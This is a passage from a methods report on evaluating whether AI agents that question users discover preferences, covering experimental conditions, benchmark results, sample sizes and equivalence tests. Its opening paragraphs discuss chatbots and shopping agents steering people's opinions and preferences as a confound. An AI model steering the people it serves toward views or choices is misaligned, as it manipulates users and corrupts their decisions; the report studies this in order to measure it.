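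This shows how easily shoppers can be led, but an ordinary agent may steer them much less, so researchers should include one as a third condition. They should also vary which questions the agents ask, since questions alone can steer people. They must randomly assign the direction of steering for each person. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation moved supporters of a basic income against it and opponents towards it. This could be pure steering, but except for people who began neutral, the person's own view determined the direction, so the chatbot may only have brought out doubts that each side already had.

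A preference that survives a retest may still be the result of persuasion. In the study of British political issues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had participants discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable or balanced. The favourable chatbot shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A retest is therefore most useful when two groups have talked to agents with opposite leanings. If the groups still differ a month later, the agents had a lasting influence. If they have converged, we can conclude only that the difference between the agents' effects didn't last.

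A study could combine these tests by randomising both the feature an agent shows and whether the agent favours it, with a further group that reads the facts on a page. That makes five groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups when about half the shoppers want a plate, a researcher needs roughly 390 people in each:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 392.

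The retest requires more participants, because some people won't come back. Schimpf and colleagues lost about a quarter of their eligible participants in two weeks, and at that rate each group would have to start with about 520 people.

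## How should a positive, zero or negative gap be read?

A study of the shoe shoppers might find that conversation scores 15 points higher than full disclosure, the same, or 10 points lower. Each result has several possible causes, and the other scores help narrow them down. In the table, "equal" means the researcher has good evidence that any difference is negligible. A non-significant test alone is not enough to show this.

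| Pattern | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| C above O, nothing else measured | Conversation beats a short request | The user held back details they already knew |
| C above D, R above D | The conversation brought out useful preferences that the full-disclosure message lacked | The user forgot to write them down, the simulator leaked them, or the agent steered the user |
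| C above D, R equal to D | The conversational form helped, for instance through extra searches or attempts | A new preference made up for a known one that the agent never collected, and the form helped too |
| C equal to D, R above D | The conversation brought out something useful, but the agent mishandled it | The recap is clearer than the full-disclosure message, or gives away part of the answer |
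| C equal to D, R equal to D | Conversation did no better than a full brief | A new preference made up for a known one that the agent never collected |
| C below D, R equal to or above D | The agent lost or confused details over several messages | The agent had fewer searches or attempts in the conversation |
| C below D, R below D | The agent failed to collect everything the user could have stated | The recap omits something the user said |
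| P below D | The model copes badly with a long list of requirements | The profile contains an error, or the difference is due to chance |

R − D is the best gap to read first, because the agent's handling of a long exchange can't affect it. But the shopper may have discovered a preference even when R − D is negative. Suppose that in the 64-pair shop the agent asks about neither of the two known preferences missing from the opening request, but shows the shopper a carbon-fibre plate, which the shopper then wants. The recap contains three preferences and scores 12.5%, against 25% for full disclosure, because the two preferences the agent missed would together have raised the score more than the discovered one did. Only a comparison of the preferences in the two messages would reveal both the discovery and the omissions.

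### When asking makes the answer worse

Conversation can even do worse than a baseline that knows nothing about the user. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) took ten existing sets of test questions, on subjects from competition maths to social reasoning, and gave each simulated user preferences about how the answer should be explained. One user, a 70-year-old flower arranger in Hanoi, needs help with a percentages problem and would like gardening analogies. GPT-4.1 graded how well each answer met each preference, and the score was the average of these grades, weighted by each preference's importance.

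The study had three conditions. In "Baseline" (O), the model saw only the problem. In "Discovery" (C), it could question the user for up to five turns before answering. In "Oracle" (P), it received the whole preference profile at the start. Despite its name, the "Discovery" condition involves no discovery in this report's sense, because the simulated user has the complete profile from the beginning and answers questions about it.

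*PrefDisco* tested 21 models on ten tasks. In 61 of the 210 combinations (29.0%), answers given after a conversation suited the user less well than the generic ones. An earlier workshop abstract reported 42.6% for 22 models, but the full paper's figure is the better one to use because its results table contains 61 negative values. Nine of those are within two points of zero, on a scale where 100 means matching the Oracle condition, and the table has no error margins, so some of the 61 may be due to chance.

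The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. Li and colleagues suggest that models over-correct, changing parts of an answer that were already fine. For example, a model that learns only about the gardening analogies might drop the step-by-step layout that the flower arranger also wanted.

The Oracle condition helps explain a second loss, in accuracy. Models solved 65.2% of problems in the baseline, 60.1% after a conversation, and 61.8% in the Oracle condition, where they had the whole profile upfront. Two-thirds of the loss (3.4 of 5.1 points) therefore appeared without any conversation. Adapting an answer to someone's tastes seems to make a maths problem harder for these models, the newest of which date from 2025. A recap control would show whether the remaining 1.7 points came from the conversational form.

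A negative gap may show only that an agent is bad at asking questions, since better questions can improve the result considerably. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) used four of the same tasks and a small statistical model that had learned which preferences tend to occur together. With this model, answers reached 80.8% alignment with users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained by trial and error to ask questions. On competition maths, the language model asked every user the same questions, whatever they answered.

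The statistical model also predicts preferences that the user never mentioned. A recap of the user's messages would leave these predictions out, so C could exceed R because the agent guessed well.

### The share of a gap recovered

Researchers often report how far conversation closes the gap between a vague request and complete information:

recovered share = (C − O) / (P − O).

*PrefDisco* uses this formula and multiplies the result by 100. Its best combination reached 40.3. The same calculation works for *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which deleted details from long office and programming tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user about them. The table shows results for 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of how well agents use software tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

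| Model | Details missing, no asking (O) | Details missing, asking allowed (C) | Original task (P) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 100% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 87% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 93% | 43% |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the share is (78 − 47) / (100 − 47) = 31/53, or about 58%.

The 100% in that calculation comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept a task only if Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved the original version at least once in three attempts, so those three models score 100% by construction. The two models not used in the selection scored 87% and 93%. If Claude Opus 4.5 solved 90% of the original tasks in a fresh set of attempts, its recovered share would rise to 72%.

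This also distorts the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest recovered share in the table partly because its ceiling is low. It scored lower than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both with and without questions.

The share of the gap that asking closes can exceed 100%. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 69% without asking, 91% with asking and 88% on the original tasks, which gives 22/19, or 116%. Asking is unlikely to be better than having the complete instructions, so chance is a more plausible explanation, especially as the denominator is only 19 points. The first two scores also come from 100 altered versions of 75 original tasks, so some tasks count more than once.

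Like P − C, the recovered share does not measure discovery. The simulated user in *LHAW* has the original instructions and a list of what the researchers deleted, so an agent that recovered 100% would only have retrieved facts the user already had. By contrast, the conversation in the 64-pair shop that scored 40% brought out one new preference, yet its recovered share is only 36%.

Replacing O with D gives a more relevant ratio, (C − D) / (P − D), which measures how much of the gap between full disclosure (D) and P the conversation closed. For the conversation that scores 40%, the ratio is 15/75, or 20%. The ratio is undefined when D and P are equal, which is reasonable if there was nothing to discover. It needs the same checks for forgetting, leaks and steering as C − D.

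### Estimating the gain without answering the question

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate the benefit of clarification without any conversation. They took 48 computer tasks and wrote six incomplete versions of each, with the goal, context or constraints ambiguous or missing. They tested five models, each with four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), and ran every combination three times, for 20,160 runs in total. When an agent asked the user a question, nobody replied.

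The researchers instead replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. If a is 1 for a run with a question and 0 for any other run, s is the run's actual result, and F is the average over three complete-information runs, then

estimated result = (1 − a)s + aF.

With the goal missing, agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs, and the estimate raised their success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. With the constraints missing, they asked a question in only 4.9% of runs, so they rarely checked whether there were any restrictions, and success rose from zero to 3.2%.

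This method avoids the quirks of a simulated user and treats all the agents alike. But as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes that the reply would restore all the missing information and that the agent would then do as well as if it had started with the complete task. In this report's terms, it assumes that C equals P whenever the agent asks anything. A vague question earns as much credit as a precise one, and any rule the agent broke before asking no longer counts against it.

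The *LHAW* results show how far off this assumption can be. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 97% of its runs when it could. It passed an average of 39.7% of the checkpoints without asking and 84.7% on the original tasks, so the *AM-Bench* method would predict

0.97 × 84.7 + 0.03 × 39.7 ≈ 83%.

The figure with real replies was 62.5%. Task selection may have inflated the 84.7% a little, but probably not enough to explain a 21-point difference. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's questions often had faults, such as asking for several things at once.

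### How many users and how many runs

A standard error measures how much an average would typically vary if the researcher repeated the study with different users. For a result that is either a success or a failure, with a success rate of 50% and 100 users, it is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to compare two such scores. If 100 users have a conversation, 100 others write a full-disclosure message, and each group's score has a standard error of 5 points, the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points. The 95% interval is then about ±14 points (1.96 × 7.1). If conversation leads by 10 points, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 4-point deficit to a 24-point lead.

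Using the same users or profiles in both conditions usually gives a more precise result, because some shoppers are hard to satisfy whatever the agent does. The researcher subtracts each user's two scores and analyses the differences. If r is the correlation between the scores, the standard error becomes

√(5² + 5² − 2 × r × 5 × 5).

When r is 0.5, the standard error is 5 points and the interval shrinks to about ±10. The researcher would then need about 196 users to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, instead of the 392 in each of two groups calculated earlier.

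Pairing is simple with simulated users, since a program can reset them. With real people, the researcher can have each person write the opening request and the full-disclosure message first and then hold the conversation. The agent can do all the one-shot tasks later, without the person. But writing the message gives people time to remember things they then mention in the conversation. To measure this effect, the researcher can have a randomly chosen group skip the message.

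Repeated runs also help, because the same agent may succeed with a user once and fail the next time. In *AM-Bench*, when the goal was ambiguous, agents succeeded in at least one of three runs 39.7% of the time, but in all three only 10.8% of the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. On a test of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference between two models that would be significant was 11 points with an unpaired analysis and 8 with a paired one. Pairing combined with averaging over repeated runs reduced it to between 2 and 4. The conversation condition needs the most repeats because its results vary most.

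Repeated runs of the same profile do not count as extra users, however. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. Suppose a researcher runs 100 profiles ten times each, and the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across profiles. Treating the results as 1,000 independent observations gives a standard error of 1.6 points, but the correct value is 3.2. Averaging the ten runs for each profile and analysing the 100 averages avoids this error. The 1,000 scenarios per task in *PrefDisco* raise a similar issue, because they pair each of 100 problems with ten users.

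Five conditions also allow ten pairwise comparisons, so one may well look significant by chance. Researchers should name the main comparison in advance and correct for the others. They can also run the full-disclosure control twice and check that the two sets of results show no gap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of check by comparing two samples from the same model.

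### Showing that there is no gap

A non-significant difference between C and D may mean that the two are nearly equal, or that the study was too small. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence tests to tell these apart. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then checks whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between minus and plus the chosen difference.

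Tomek and colleagues suggest deriving the bounds from the theory under test. In the 64-pair shop, a new preference adds 25 points for a shopper who forms one. If a researcher cares about discovery only when at least one shopper in five forms a new preference, the smallest average effect of interest is 25 × 0.2 = 5 points, so the bounds are ±5 points.

With 100 paired users and a standard error of 5 points, the 90% interval is about ±8 points. It is wider than the bounds, so even an observed gap of exactly zero would be inconclusive. The differences between each user's two scores then have a standard deviation of 50 points. If the true gap is zero, an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence takes about

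(1.645 + 1.282)² × 50² / 5² ≈ 857 users.

If averaging over repeated runs halved the standard deviation, about 214 would be enough. Claims of no gap therefore often need a larger study than claims of a gap.

The researcher also has to test the difference that matches the claim. Showing that C and D are equivalent supports the claim that the conversational agent works no better than a full brief. It doesn't show that users discovered nothing, because handling losses may have cancelled the benefit of discovery. To support that claim, the researcher should test R − D and check that the recap contains no preferences missing from the full-disclosure message.

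### A reporting checklist

1. Say which of the five conditions you ran, and publish an example of each one-shot message.
2. For each preference in the scoring key, say whether the user could have stated it at the start.
3. Explain how you chose the tasks. If you used a model's results to choose them, run that model again on the selected tasks before reporting its ceiling.
4. Report the attempts, searches, computation and user effort in each condition.
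5. Give the number of users or profiles and the number of runs for each, and say whether the score is an average or the best of several attempts.
6. For each main comparison, report both scores, the paired difference and its 95% interval.
7. If you claim that there is no gap, give the equivalence bounds, your reason for choosing them and the 90% interval.
8. If you report a recovered share, give the three scores behind it.
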